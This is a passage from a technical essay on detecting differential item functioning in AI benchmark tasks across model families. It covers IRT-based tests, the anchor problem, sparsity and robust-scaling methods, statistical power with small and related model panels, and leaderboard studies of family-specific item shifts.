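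For a likelihood-ratio test, the analyst fits the model twice, once with equal parameters for that item and once with separate ones. Twice the difference in log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution if the item is invariant. With two parameters at stake, a value above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. A Wald test needs only the fit with separate parameters. If d is the pair of differences (a_B − a_A, b_B − b_A) and V is their estimated covariance matrix, the test statistic is

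$$W = d^{\top} V^{-1} d$$

and analysts compare it with the same cut-off. Both tests catch non-uniform DIF, because a is one of the two parameters. They generally need larger samples than the tests based on total scores, which is a serious limitation when the test-takers are AI models.

The Wald test is only as accurate as V. When Lord used it in 1977 to compare Black and White students on 85 SAT items, his software treated the ability estimates as exact. Thissen explains that this made V too small and the test statistics too large.

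Thissen tests each of the 76 words in his spelling test for DIF, using all the other words as anchors. If no word had DIF, 76 tests at the 5% level would still produce about four false alarms. He therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which holds the expected share of false alarms among the flagged words to 5%. The likelihood-ratio test flags 18 words. A Wald test flags all of them except "tableaux".

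In multi-group factor analysis, the analyst tests the levels of invariance in order, from configural to scalar, and checks whether each step makes the fit significantly worse. If the fit worsens when the loadings are made equal across groups, at least one item has non-uniform DIF. If it worsens only when the intercepts are also made equal, the DIF is uniform. To find the items responsible, the analyst can release the constraints on one item at a time.

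Another option is the MIMIC (multiple indicators, multiple causes) model, in which group membership can affect responses to an item through ability or directly, and a direct effect is DIF. The standard version assumes that each item's discrimination is equal across groups, so it detects only uniform DIF unless the analyst adds an interaction between group and ability.

| Method | Basis for matching | Detects non-uniform DIF? |
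|---|---|---|
| Mantel–Haenszel | Total score | Not reliably |
| SIBTEST | Score on the other items | Only in its "crossing" version |
| Logistic regression | Observed ability estimate | Yes, through β₃ |
| IRT likelihood-ratio and Wald tests | Latent ability, scaled by anchors | Yes, through a |
| Multi-group factor analysis | Latent ability, scaled by constrained items | Yes, through the loadings |
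| MIMIC | Latent ability, scaled by anchors | Only with an interaction term |

### The circularity

All of these tests match models on ability using items that may themselves have DIF. *Item Response Theory* (2021) notes that the Mantel–Haenszel test implicitly assumes the remaining items are free of it. Leaving the item under study out of the total score does not help if other items also have DIF, and IRT tests have the same problem if their anchor items do.

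Wallin and Huang illustrate the consequences with five items in the Rasch model. At equal ability, the first three are equally hard for both groups, while the fourth is 0.6 logits easier for the second group and the fifth is 0.8 logits easier. The table shows what an analyst would find with three anchors, with family B as the second group. The third row adds a common default, which treats the average item as invariant.

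| Anchor | Apparent advantage of B on items 1–3 | On item 4 | On item 5 | Error in B's mean ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1–3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Item 5 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Average of all five | −0.28 | 0.32 | 0.52 | +0.28 |

With item 5 as the anchor, the item with the most differential item functioning (DIF) appears to have none, and the three items without DIF all seem to disadvantage family B. All three versions predict the same responses, so we cannot choose between them by comparing how well they fit.

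The traditional remedy is purification. The analyst tests every item against all the others, removes the flagged items from the anchor set, re-estimates ability from the rest and tests every item again. These steps are repeated until the flagged set stops changing. In an early example, Lord flagged 46 of 85 SAT items in the first round. He then re-estimated ability from the 32 items with the least sign of DIF, retested all 85 and flagged 38.

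Purification works well when a few items are faulty, but it can make the results worse when many are. Suppose two families are equally able, but developer B's training data contained solutions to six of ten tasks, making each of the six one logit easier for its models. An analyst who starts by treating the average task as invariant will conclude that family B is 0.6 logits more able. The six contaminated tasks will then seem only 0.4 logits easier for family B, while the four clean ones will seem 0.6 logits harder. On the ETS scale these shifts are 0.94 and 1.41 in size, so with a cut-off of 1 the analyst removes the four clean tasks. In the next round, the six contaminated tasks show no differential functioning relative to one another, so purification stops. The analyst wrongly reports that family B is one logit more able and that the four clean tasks are unfair to it.

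In this example, the faulty items hide one another (masking) and make good items look faulty (swamping). Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, raise a further objection that applies even when purification finds the right anchors. The same data are used to choose the anchors and test the items, so the final p-values don't reflect the uncertainty in choosing the anchors. A nominal 5% test may therefore give false alarms more than 5% of the time.

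### Why the responses cannot settle the matter

More data would not solve the problem in the ten-task example, because responses alone cannot separate a shift common to all items from a difference in ability. To see this for items of any discrimination, write the log-odds of success on item j as a_jθ + d_j for family A and a_jθ + d_j + γ_j for family B, so that γ_j is the item's DIF. Now raise the ability of every model in family B by any constant c, and reduce each γ_j by a_jc. For family B,

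$$a_j(\theta + c) + d_j + (\gamma_j - a_j c) = a_j\theta + d_j + \gamma_j$$

so every predicted chance of success is the same as before. Chen and colleagues add that in this model, with at least three items and very large groups, this is the only ambiguity left. When discriminations may differ as well, the unit of family B's scale is also undetermined.

Differences between items don't have this problem. In the Rasch model, the shift changes every γ_j by the same amount, so γ_j − γ_l stays the same for any pair of items. For the ten tasks, the data can establish that the gap between the families differs by one logit between the two blocks, but not which block contains the differential functioning. *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty* (Lyu, Wang and Xu, 2025) describes a similar case, where the same responses fit two explanations. In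 one, the first group is less able and 40% of the items favour it. In the other, the groups are equally able and the other 60% of the items favour the second group.

A DIF finding always depends on the assumption that the anchors are unbiased, so a report that task 7 is biased against family B should name the anchors used.

### Replacing known anchors with an assumption

Newer methods resolve the ambiguity without requiring the analyst to name the anchors. They rely instead on an assumption about the overall pattern of DIF, most often that it is sparse, meaning that most items have none.

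Chen and colleagues assume that of all the equally well-fitting solutions, the true one has the smallest total amount of DIF, adding up the sizes of the γ_j. Their procedure first fits a MIMIC model with an arbitrary item as the anchor, which need not be a good one. It then finds the shift c that minimizes

$$\sum_j |\gamma_j - a_j c|$$

and subtracts a_jc from each estimate. If all the discriminations are equal to 1, c is simply the median of the γ_j. To obtain confidence intervals and p-values, the procedure draws thousands of sets of parameters from their estimated sampling distribution and repeats the minimization for each. The p-values therefore take into account the uncertainty in where the scale's zero lies.

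With equal discriminations, the assumption is guaranteed to hold when more than half of the items are free of DIF. If the largest discrimination is twice the smallest, more than two thirds must be free of DIF to guarantee it. The assumption can also hold with fewer DIF-free items if the DIF is balanced. If three tasks favour family A, three favour family B and four favour neither, the median is still zero. But in the contaminated set above, where six of the ten tasks favour family B, the median is one logit. The method would then make the same mistake as purification, and its p-values would not reveal the mistake because they are valid only under the assumption.

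The basic version covers uniform DIF between two groups. Chen and colleagues outline extensions to more groups and to non-uniform DIF. These extensions require similar sparsity assumptions for each group and for the discrimination parameters.

#### Penalties, and several families at once

A related approach, the lasso, minimizes the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the |γ_j|, which shrinks small DIF effects to exactly zero. The items whose effects are zero become the anchors. This approach also relies on sparsity, and the result depends on the choice of λ. Chen and colleagues' estimate is the limit of the lasso estimate as λ approaches zero. In their simulations, the two methods classify items about equally well when the DIF is large, so the main advantage of their method is its valid p-values. *Statistical inference for the penalized EM algorithm to test differential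 item functioning* (2023) corrects the bias that the penalty introduces, which also allows valid tests. In simulations, the corrected estimates are less biased but also less precise.

With more than two families, the usual lasso compares each family with one reference family. If Llama is the reference, the penalty does not act directly on a difference between Qwen and Gemma, and the results may change with a different reference. Lyu and colleagues instead penalize the differences between all pairs of groups. For five families, this means ten comparisons per item rather than four.

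They give an example of an invariant item whose estimated difficulties in four groups are 0, −0.1, 0.1 and 0. Measured against the first group, the absolute differences add up to 0.2, but over all six pairs they add up to 0.6. The stronger penalty makes it more likely that the estimates will merge and the item will become an anchor. To avoid shrinking genuine large differences as well, Lyu and colleagues cap the penalty on each difference d:

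$$J_\tau(d) = \min(|d|, \tau)$$

The penalty stops increasing once a difference exceeds the threshold τ. In the paper's simulations, the method identifies items with DIF more accurately than existing penalties, even with several small groups. Small groups benefit because the method pulls their parameters towards those of the other groups. The method assumes that most differences between groups are zero, so it would probably do poorly on a new developer's models if they differ from all the others on most tasks.

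*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, uses a penalty with two levels, one for whether an item has any DIF and one for the groups in which it occurs. In simulations, this penalty recovers small effects that the lasso misses. The thesis also applies a related model to the responses of five open-weight language models, using 6,005 prompt formats as the groups instead of model families. Changing the prompt can alter both the difficulty of a task and the capability a model displays, so the analysis still has to separate DIF from ability.

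Zheng and Yang define zero DIF in another way in their study of model families. They first predict each model's success on each item from patterns in the response data, without using family labels. They then estimate how far each family departs from the prediction, and require these departures to sum to zero across families on each item. A family's DIF on an item is therefore its deviation from the average family, not from a family or item known to be sound. The first step can use up to 256 dimensions, so it may also account for part of what another analyst would count as DIF, such as one family's advantage on an entire topic.

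#### Robust scaling

Halpin's robust scaling (2024) starts from the linking problem. The analyst calibrates each family separately, as for an ordinary link, then estimates the linking constant from each item on its own. In the earlier example, where the fifth of five anchors was two logits harder for family B, the first four items each give a constant of 1 and the fifth gives −1. The error came from using their ordinary mean, 0.6.

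As Thissen explains from an early manuscript, Halpin replaces the mean with a robust estimate of the centre that uses Tukey's bisquare weights. An item at the centre gets a weight of 1. The weight falls smoothly as an item's constant moves away from the centre and reaches zero at a cut-off k:

$$w(r) = \left(1 - (r/k)^2\right)^2 \ \text{ for } |r| < k, \qquad w(r) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

where r is the item's distance from the centre. The procedure recalculates the centre and the weights until they settle. With precise estimates, the fifth anchor gets a weight of zero, and the constant comes out at the correct value of 1. The weights thus detect DIF and protect the link from it in the same calculation, which makes the method attractive as a remedy as well as a test. Halpin also provides a Wald test that covers slopes and intercepts together, so it can catch non-uniform DIF.

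Robust scaling assumes that the invariant items form the main cluster of constants. These items don't have to be identified in advance, and the method can give extreme outliers zero weight, but it cannot distinguish a cluster of clean items from a larger cluster of contaminated ones. In the contaminated ten-task set, six items give one constant and four give another, so the method would probably use the constant from the larger cluster. Thissen reports that a similar robust method by Wang, Liu and Liu outperformed likelihood-ratio tests in simulations but began to fail when half of the items had DIF.

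On real data, whether a borderline item is flagged often depends on the method. Of the 18 spelling words that the likelihood-ratio test flagged, Halpin's test also flagged 13 and a lasso flagged 14. Only 11 were flagged by all four methods that Thissen tried, which included the Wald test. The lasso also flagged nine words that the likelihood-ratio test did not.

#### When no item is exactly invariant

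Sparsity is a poor assumption if every item differs a little between families. Bayesian methods for approximate invariance instead give each group difference a prior distribution concentrated near zero, without requiring any difference to be exactly zero. They assume that the differences are small and roughly cancel out. If most of the differences favour one family, that family's estimated ability will include part of the advantage.

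An average can also be a poor reference when the items fall into two groups. Thissen describes a study by Sharp and colleagues that compared adolescents with adults on nine diagnostic criteria for borderline personality disorder. Every criterion had significant DIF relative to the average of the nine. Adults more often received higher ratings on four of them, including emptiness and fear of abandonment, and adolescents on the other five, including impulsivity and uncontrolled anger. The researchers had to look at the content of the criteria to make sense of the result.

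Thissen therefore recommends designated anchors, which the analyst chooses using expert judgment as well as statistics. In two studies of clinical scales translated from English into Mandarin, experts picked the item that best represented the trait. The analysts then added every item that showed no DIF relative to it, and repeated this until every remaining item showed DIF. On some scales, only one or two of the nine or eleven items were left out of the anchor set, but on others almost all were, which suggested that the trait did not exist in the same form in both cultures. For the two developers' cyber tasks, a natural starting point would be unpublished tasks written after both models' training data were collected. That would rule out leaked solutions as a cause of DIF, although the tasks could still suit one developer's tools or training methods better than the other's.

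## Can these tests work with so few and such closely related models?

Psychometricians developed DIF tests for large groups of people. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (Lee, 2026) analysed 504 sets of human responses, each from at least 500 people. The median set had about 1,410 people and 19 items. AI evaluations instead have many items and few test-takers, and a hazard assessment may cover only a dozen models.

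### The smallest shift that a panel can reveal

Suppose each family supplies n models of about equal ability, and each model attempts a task once. If the success rates are p_A and p_B, the standard error of the difference in log-odds is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n\,p_A(1-p_A)} + \frac{1}{n\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

With ten models per family and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √0.8, or 0.89 logits. A difference is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds 1.75 logits (1.96 standard errors). The table gives the same calculation for other panel sizes.

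| Independent models per family | Standard error (logits) | Smallest significant gap (logits) | Chance of detecting a one-logit shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.15 | 2.26 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.75 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.63 | 1.24 | 35% |
| 63 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 80% |
| 500 | 0.13 | 0.25 | Over 99% |

The number of models needed is proportional to the inverse square of the shift, and detecting a shift of half a logit 80% of the time would take about 250 models per family. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues cover 192 models in what they call the largest psychometric analysis of safety evaluations to date. If those models were split evenly among five families, each would have about 38, and gaps above 0.9 logits would be statistically significant if all the models were independent.

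These figures are also a best case, because the standard error is smallest at a success rate of 50%. If only 10% of models solve the task, as may happen with the hardest cyber tasks, the standard error for ten models per family is 1.49 and the smallest significant gap is 2.9 logits. The normal approximation behind the formula is also rough with so few models. Under Fisher's exact test, which doesn't need the approximation, the difference between 8 and 3 successes out of 10 is not significant (p = 0.07), but the difference between 8 and 2 is (p = 0.02).

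Adding models from only one family soon stops reducing the standard error much. If a new developer has only two models, the standard error cannot fall below 1.41 logits, even with thousands of models from other developers, and gaps below 2.8 logits will go undetected. *Effect of Unequal Sample Sizes on the Power of DIF Detection* (Awuor, 2008) simulated unequal groups of this kind for the Mantel–Haenszel test and SIBTEST.

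Low power also distorts the findings that reach significance. With ten models per family, the test flags a true shift of one logit only if the estimated shift is at least 1.75 logits, so every correct flag overstates the shift by 75% or more.

### Why runs and fine-tunes are not new models

The easiest way to get more data is to run the same models again, which does reduce noise. On *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several cognitive domains, the largest swings between runs were about as large as the gaps between neighbouring models on the leaderboard, so the study recommends several runs for fine-grained ranking. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* that identical prompts can produce inconsistent outputs even under greedy decoding, where a model always picks its most probable next token.

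However, equally able models from one family can also differ in their chance of solving a particular task, for instance because one of them saw a similar exploit in training. Let s be the standard deviation of those chances around the family's average p. If each model makes R attempts, the variance of one model's observed success rate is

$$s^2 + \frac{p(1-p)-s^2}{R}$$

More runs shrink only the second term. With p = 0.5, s = 0.2 and ten models per family, the standard error of the difference between the families' success rates is 22 percentage points with one run per model, 11 with ten runs and 9.2 with a hundred. Most of the improvement in this example therefore comes from the first ten runs. Without more models, the standard error cannot fall below 8.9 points.

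If an analyst enters every run as a separate test-taker, the standard error will nevertheless keep falling as runs are added. In the same example, a nominal 5% test would give false alarms 21% of the time with ten runs per model and 63% with a hundred. Averaging each model's runs before comparing models avoids this. *Messier* (2026), a corpus of results from AI agents, takes a similar precaution with items by not giving more weight to tasks with more repeated trials.

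Fine-tunes and merges cause a less visible version of the same error, known as pseudo-replication, in which an analyst treats related observations as independent. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, took 1,000 open models from a public leaderboard and found that they reduced to 869 distinct checkpoints and only 50 combinations of base family and size. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the effective sample size in such cases:

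$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the number of fine-tunes per base model, and ρ is the correlation between two fine-tunes of the same base in how they depart from the family's average on the task. Suppose each family has 50 checkpoints, ten fine-tunes from each of five base models, and ρ is 0.6. The effective number is then 7.8 per family, and the smallest significant gap should be about 2 logits. An analyst who treats the 50 models as independent will put it at 0.78 logits and raise false alarms 44% of the time. A merge of two base models is harder to count because it resembles both parents.

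Paquin and Jain consider the redundancy harmless for item parameters estimated from all thousand models, though they warn that it inflates quantities counted over models. Redundancy is more likely to distort comparisons between families. Their Mantel–Haenszel analysis compares three families with 319 Llama models and puts between 30% and 45% of MMLU's items in class B or C, depending on the family. If most models in one of those families descend from one or two base models, some of the flagged items may reflect peculiarities of those base models. Such differences are real for the base models' descendants but are weak evidence about the developer's next base model.

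### Estimating ability from a small panel

The calculations so far assume that the analyst already knows which models are equally able. In practice the analyst has to estimate ability and item parameters from the same responses, and Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well this works on data shaped like those from AI benchmarks. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated responses under three common IRT models, which meant that they knew the true values. They then ran four estimation tools from recent benchmark studies over 18,000 conditions:

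- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of ability to find the item parameters that best explain the responses.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many samples of the parameters in proportion to how well they fit the data and the prior.
- Variational inference replaces that exact but slow calculation with a simpler distribution that approximates it.
- The pseudo-Siamese estimator is a neural network that learns abilities and item parameters together.

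Jiang and colleagues tested whether estimators could finish the calculation and how well they recovered model rankings and item characteristics and predicted performance. Classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable estimators could handle the size, but their rankings and item-level results could be unreliable when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed. The faster tools are therefore least trustworthy for an assessor with a dozen models and several hundred tasks. A DIF analysis is more demanding than these simulations because it estimates item parameters separately for each family and then takes the difference between two noisy estimates.

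Qu and colleagues ran into both problems. The R package mirt, which uses marginal maximum likelihood, failed to converge on four of six leaderboard benchmarks, even with 2,211 models. In their simulations, py-irt, which uses variational inference, was substantially less accurate than the other methods. They were promoting a faster method of their own, but their results agree with those of Jiang and colleagues, who compared existing tools.

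Some simulations give more favourable results. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports that when data are sparse and tasks differ in difficulty, IRT recovers the true ranking but simple averages do not. However, the study generated its data to be compatible with the two-parameter model, and it describes itself as a comparison of estimators rather than proof that real benchmarks fit that model. These results therefore don't show how IRT behaves when items work differently in different families.

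Tests for DIF also need accurate standard errors, which some of the scalable tools do not supply. The pseudo-Siamese estimator gives only point estimates. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds uncertainty afterwards, but only for the network's last layer, so it may miss some of the uncertainty from earlier layers. Variational inference does estimate uncertainty, but Paquin and Jain caution that the common "mean-field" version underestimates it. A Wald test based on that estimate would flag too many items, for the same reason that Lord's test did in 1977.

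#### Skewed and clustered abilities

Many tools assume that ability follows a normal distribution, but human data often depart from this. Lee fitted each of the 504 data sets twice, once with a normal distribution and once with a flexible one estimated from the responses. The two distributions' cumulative probabilities differed by at least 10 percentage points somewhere on the ability scale in more than half of the data sets, and by at least 20 in nearly a fifth. The tests' estimated reliability usually changed little when Lee held the item estimates fixed, but refitting the whole model changed it more in some data sets. Lee treats these changes as sensitivity to an assumption, since neither fit is known to be correct.

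The abilities of AI models are unlikely to be any closer to a bell curve, because developers release models in a few sizes and many evaluators choose whichever models are popular. Fitted abilities in *Messier* have a skewness of −0.98, meaning a long tail of weak models. If one family has such a tail and another does not, a method that assumes the same bell curve for both can distort their item difficulty estimates differently, which may look like DIF.

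Differences in task difficulty are also hard to detect when a family's models cluster at a few ability levels. Suppose half of family B's models have an ability of −1.5 and the other half 1.5, and a task has a discrimination of 4. About 51% of the models will solve the task if its difficulty is −0.5, and about 49% will if its difficulty is 0.5. Results from twenty models could not distinguish these two tasks, although a model with an ability of 0 would have an 88% chance of solving the first and a 12% chance of solving the second. The assessor should therefore plot the abilities of both families before testing for DIF. Where the distributions do not overlap, there are no equally able models to compare.

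### Testing thousands of items at once

A benchmark such as MMLU has 14,042 questions. If none had DIF, independent tests at the 5% level would flag about 700. Corrections for multiple testing can remove most of these false alarms, but in a small panel of models they may also remove every correctly flagged question.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten models per family, the most extreme possible result is that all ten from one family solve a task and all ten from the other fail. Fisher's exact test gives this result a p-value of about 1 in 92,000, so it is not significant after correction if the benchmark has more than about 4,600 items. With six models per family, the limit is 23 items. An assessor who ran a dozen models on 100 cyber tasks and used this correction could not flag any task, whatever the responses were.

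The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient, but with a dozen models and 100 tasks, it would flag none of the tasks unless at least five separated the families completely.

Without a correction, most flags can be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks have a shift of one logit and the rest have none. With ten models per family, the test will flag about 20 of the shifted tasks and 45 of the others, so 69% of the flags are false. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study for ACT, gives the same warning about human tests on which only about 5% of items are flagged, and adds that a higher threshold would also miss more of the items that really have DIF.

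Items, like models, can be related to one another. Paquin and Jain tested whether features of a question's text, such as the density of named entities, predict difficulty the same way in science and mathematics as in other subjects. Treating all 14,042 questions as independent gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²⁵. Allowing for the grouping of questions into 57 subjects raised it to 0.0009, and a bootstrap suited to a small number of clusters raised it to 0.06. After correction for multiple testing, five of the nine features showed a significant difference when questions were treated as independent, but only one did under the bootstrap.

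### What priors, pooling and splits can repair

A prior distribution can stop a small panel from producing wild estimates. Suppose the assessor expects DIF to be centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. If ten models per family show a gap of 2 logits on a task, the estimate becomes

$$2 \times \frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 0.89^2} \approx 0.48$$

with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 1.3. This is a sensible summary of weak evidence. But if the task really was 2 logits harder for family B, the prior has hidden most of the problem, and only more models could reveal it.

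Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior's spread from all the items together. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) covers these methods and ETS's minimum sample sizes for DIF analysis. The methods suit AI benchmarks in one respect, since a benchmark with 1,000 items can show that DIF is present overall even when no single item reaches significance. For example, if chance alone would give the estimated gaps a variance of 0.8 and the observed variance is 1.05, the excess is about seven times its standard error, assuming errors are independent across items. But that assumption is doubtful when the same twenty models answer every item, and a few base models with unusual strengths could produce the excess by themselves.

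Partial pooling can also be applied to the models. A hierarchical model can give families, base models and fine-tunes separate levels, so that ten fine-tunes of one base no longer count as ten independent observations. With only two or three base models per family, however, the data provide little information about how much base models vary, and the width of the final interval depends heavily on the prior. The gains from shared structure may also be modest. *Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that shared structure reduced estimation error by up to 10% in data from 70 models. By comparison, doubling the number of independent models would reduce a standard error by 29%.

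Splitting the panel can show whether a result depends on particular models, but the type of split matters. Paquin and Jain calibrated MMLU on two random halves of 500 models and found a correlation of 0.992 between the two sets of item difficulties. Both halves contain fine-tunes of the same base models, so close agreement is unsurprising. When they compared 99 early models with 606 recent ones, the correlation fell to 0.832, against a maximum attainable value of 0.967.

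Zheng and Yang estimate item–family effects separately in two sets of models with no owner in common, which is a stricter split than random halves. An effect that appears in both sets is unlikely to come from one owner's habits, but it could still come from a single base model that many owners fine-tuned. Only a split by base model would rule that out. Splitting doesn't add any models, and each half has less statistical power than the full set.

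Pooling over items can help more, if the assessor chooses the groups of items in advance. With 50 published and 50 unpublished tasks and ten models per family, a shift shared by all the published tasks would be significant at about 0.35 logits, compared with 1.75 for a single task. If individual models also vary by half a logit in how much the published tasks favour them, the threshold rises to about 0.56. A dozen models might therefore be enough to judge whether publication changed the difficulty of a whole block of tasks, though they are too few to judge a single task such as task 7.

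### Reading a null result

With ten models per family, a test will miss a one-logit shift four times out of five, so we should expect to read that "no item showed significant DIF" whether or not the items are invariant. The confidence interval is more informative. If the estimated gap on a task is 0.3 logits with a standard error of 0.89, the interval runs from −1.4 to 2.0, which includes large shifts in favour of either family.

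To argue for invariance, the assessor has to show that any DIF is too small to matter. An equivalence test does this by setting the largest harmless shift and checking whether the data rule out anything bigger. If the assessor adopts the ETS limit for negligible DIF, a Δ of 1 (0.43 logits), an item passes at the 5% level only when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.43 and 0.43. Even if the estimated gap is exactly zero, this takes at least 120 independent models per family. An item with no DIF would need about 380 per family to have an 80% chance of passing. Few developers have trained anywhere near that many independent base models, so assessors cannot meet this standard for a single task in a hazard assessment.

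The mistake is most harmful when analysts use null results to choose anchors. Purification and the designated-anchor procedure both let unflagged items into the anchor set. In a panel of ten models per family, about 80% of the items with a one-logit shift would pass either screen and help to set the scale. Assessors with panels this small should choose anchors mainly for reasons that don't depend on the panel, such as how and when the task was written, and report the smallest shift that the screening could have detected.

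## Do item difficulties shift between model families?

A dozen models are too few to test whether a task is equally hard for equally able models from two families. Public leaderboards record item-by-item responses from thousands of open models. Studies of these responses find differences between families even after adjusting for ability. These differences often reverse the order of models with nearly equal scores but leave most of the overall ranking unchanged.

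### Rescoring models on the most stable items

Zheng and Yang tested how restricting a benchmark to the items on which families differ least affects the ranking. They used MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks), HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage) and WinoGrande. Each benchmark has between 1,267 and 14,042 items and responses from between 1,823 and 5,000 models.

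They divided the models into two halves by owner, the account that uploaded a model, so that no owner appears in both. The analysis then has three steps:

1. In one half, estimate each family's departure from the label-free prediction described earlier. The gap between the most and least favoured families on an item is the item's DIF.
2. Group the items by topic and difficulty, and keep the half of each group with the least DIF. Weight the kept items so that every group counts as much as it did before.
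3. Score the models in the other half on these items.

Zheng and Yang then swap the two halves and repeat the analysis, so a model's score never depends on items selected using its owner's models. For the rankings, they keep one model per owner and family, which leaves 204 to 673 models per benchmark.

Removing any half of a test's items reorders some models by chance. To measure this, Zheng and Yang drew 1,000 random subsets with the same number of items from each group. The table compares the two kinds of subset on near-tied pairs, which are pairs of models from different owners and families whose full scores differ by at most one percentage point.

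| Benchmark | Rank correlation, low-DIF items with full test | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | .924 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | .915 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | .930 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | .948 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | .900 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The rank correlations are high, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all cross-family pairs change order. Near-tied pairs change order much more often. On MMLU-Pro, a model that leads another by up to a point on the full test also leads on the low-DIF items only slightly more than half the time. In the first four benchmarks, none of the 1,000 random subsets reversed as many near-tied pairs as the low-DIF items did.

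WinoGrande shows no such excess. It is by far the shortest of the five tests, which is probably why random halves already reverse a third of its near ties. The null result is somewhat uncertain, because an excess of 6.4 percentage points appeared when Zheng and Yang left out the Mistral and Mixtral models.

### How much of the excess comes from family?

Two other analyses make the family effect look smaller than it does in the previous table. Zheng and Yang repeated the comparison for near-tied models from the same family, and repeated the original comparison with a different method of adjusting for ability. The next table gives the excess of low-DIF over random reversals, in percentage points.

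| Benchmark | Different families | Same family | Different families, second estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 28.6 | 10.5 | 23.1 |
| BBH | 16.9 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| MMLU | 24.4 | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| HellaSwag | 19.5 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| WinoGrande | −0.9 | −0.8 | 2.7 |

An advantage shared by a whole family cannot reverse the ranking of two models from that family, so the excess of about 10 points among same-family pairs must come from something else that changes when an analyst selects items for low DIF. The selected items may, for example, discriminate less between strong and weak models. However, cross-family pairs still had an excess of 14 to 24 points in the first four benchmarks when the random subsets also matched the low-DIF items on discrimination. Zheng and Yang estimate that, after allowing for the same-family effect, cross-family pairs have an additional excess of 6.7 to 18.0 points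 in these benchmarks. They added this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

The first estimator approximates multidimensional IRT by breaking the response matrix into a limited number of patterns, while the second fits the item and ability parameters directly. With the second estimator, the cross-family excess falls by more than half on BBH and MMLU, to less than the first estimator gave for same-family pairs. Zheng and Yang did not repeat the same-family comparison with the second estimator, so it is unclear how much of the remaining excess on those two benchmarks is due to family. The evidence for a family effect is strongest on MMLU-Pro, where the excess barely shrinks. Jiang and colleagues found item-level estimates to be unreliable in some conditions typical of AI benchmarks, so it is unsurprising that the size of the excess depends so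 much on the estimator.

The low-DIF ranking is not a corrected ranking, because Zheng and Yang say that their low-DIF items do not define a better measure and do not justify removing the others. The differences that remain after their adjustment may reflect some capability that the adjustment missed. They tried to test this by swapping low-DIF items for others that made similar demands, but on MMLU-Pro, BBH and MMLU they found matches within half a logit for less than 0.3% of the scoring weight.

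### Do the same items shift in new models?

Zheng and Yang estimated the shifts separately in each half, which shows how far the shifts reappear in models from other owners. The median correlation across families between the two sets of estimates ranged from .31 on HellaSwag to .59 on BBH. Of the fifth of items with the most DIF in one half, 32% to 39% were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. For 44% to 73% of the items in both top fifths, the most favoured family was the same in both halves. All of these figures were higher than in any of 500 random permutations.

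The shifts are therefore partly real, but lists of individual items are unstable. More than 60% of the items that looked worst in one half were not among the worst in the other. An assessor who deletes the tasks with the largest estimated DIF would probably delete mostly different tasks after testing another set of models, even with hundreds of models in each set. Results for whole topics are much more stable. Zheng and Yang identified the topics that most helped or hurt each family in one half, and in 58 of 60 checks the effect had the same direction in the other half.

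Stable shifts need not change a ranking, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel in a total score. WinoGrande's shifts replicated with a correlation of .47, but scoring models on only its low-DIF items reversed the order of nearly tied models no more often than scoring them on random items did.

No family's scores rose consistently on the low-DIF items. The average score of Gemma models rose by 2.0 points on MMLU but fell by 0.5 points on HellaSwag, with the same models compared on both. Llama models lost 1.5 points on HellaSwag and gained 0.1 on WinoGrande. An assessor therefore cannot estimate a family's correction on one benchmark and apply it to another.

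Zheng and Yang also looked for question features that might explain the shifts. They took 250 items with high DIF in both halves and paired each with a low-DIF item of similar topic and difficulty. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 labelled every question for ten yes-or-no features, such as quantitative reasoning, negation and wordplay, without being given its DIF or the family it favoured. No feature differed reliably between the two sets. The largest difference was in spatial or temporal reasoning, which one model labelled 9.6 points less often in the high-DIF items, but the other model's labels differed by only 0.8 points. Finer features could still matter, and nobody checked the labels against human judgments. Training data, tokenizers and post-training are other possible causes, but they may not be detectable from a question's text.

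### Large differences within a family

The excess among same-family pairs suggests that models from one family can also differ in which items they find hard. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, show how large such differences can be. They analyse the responses of 1,348 models to BBH's 5,761 items with a latent space item response model, which places models and items on a common map:

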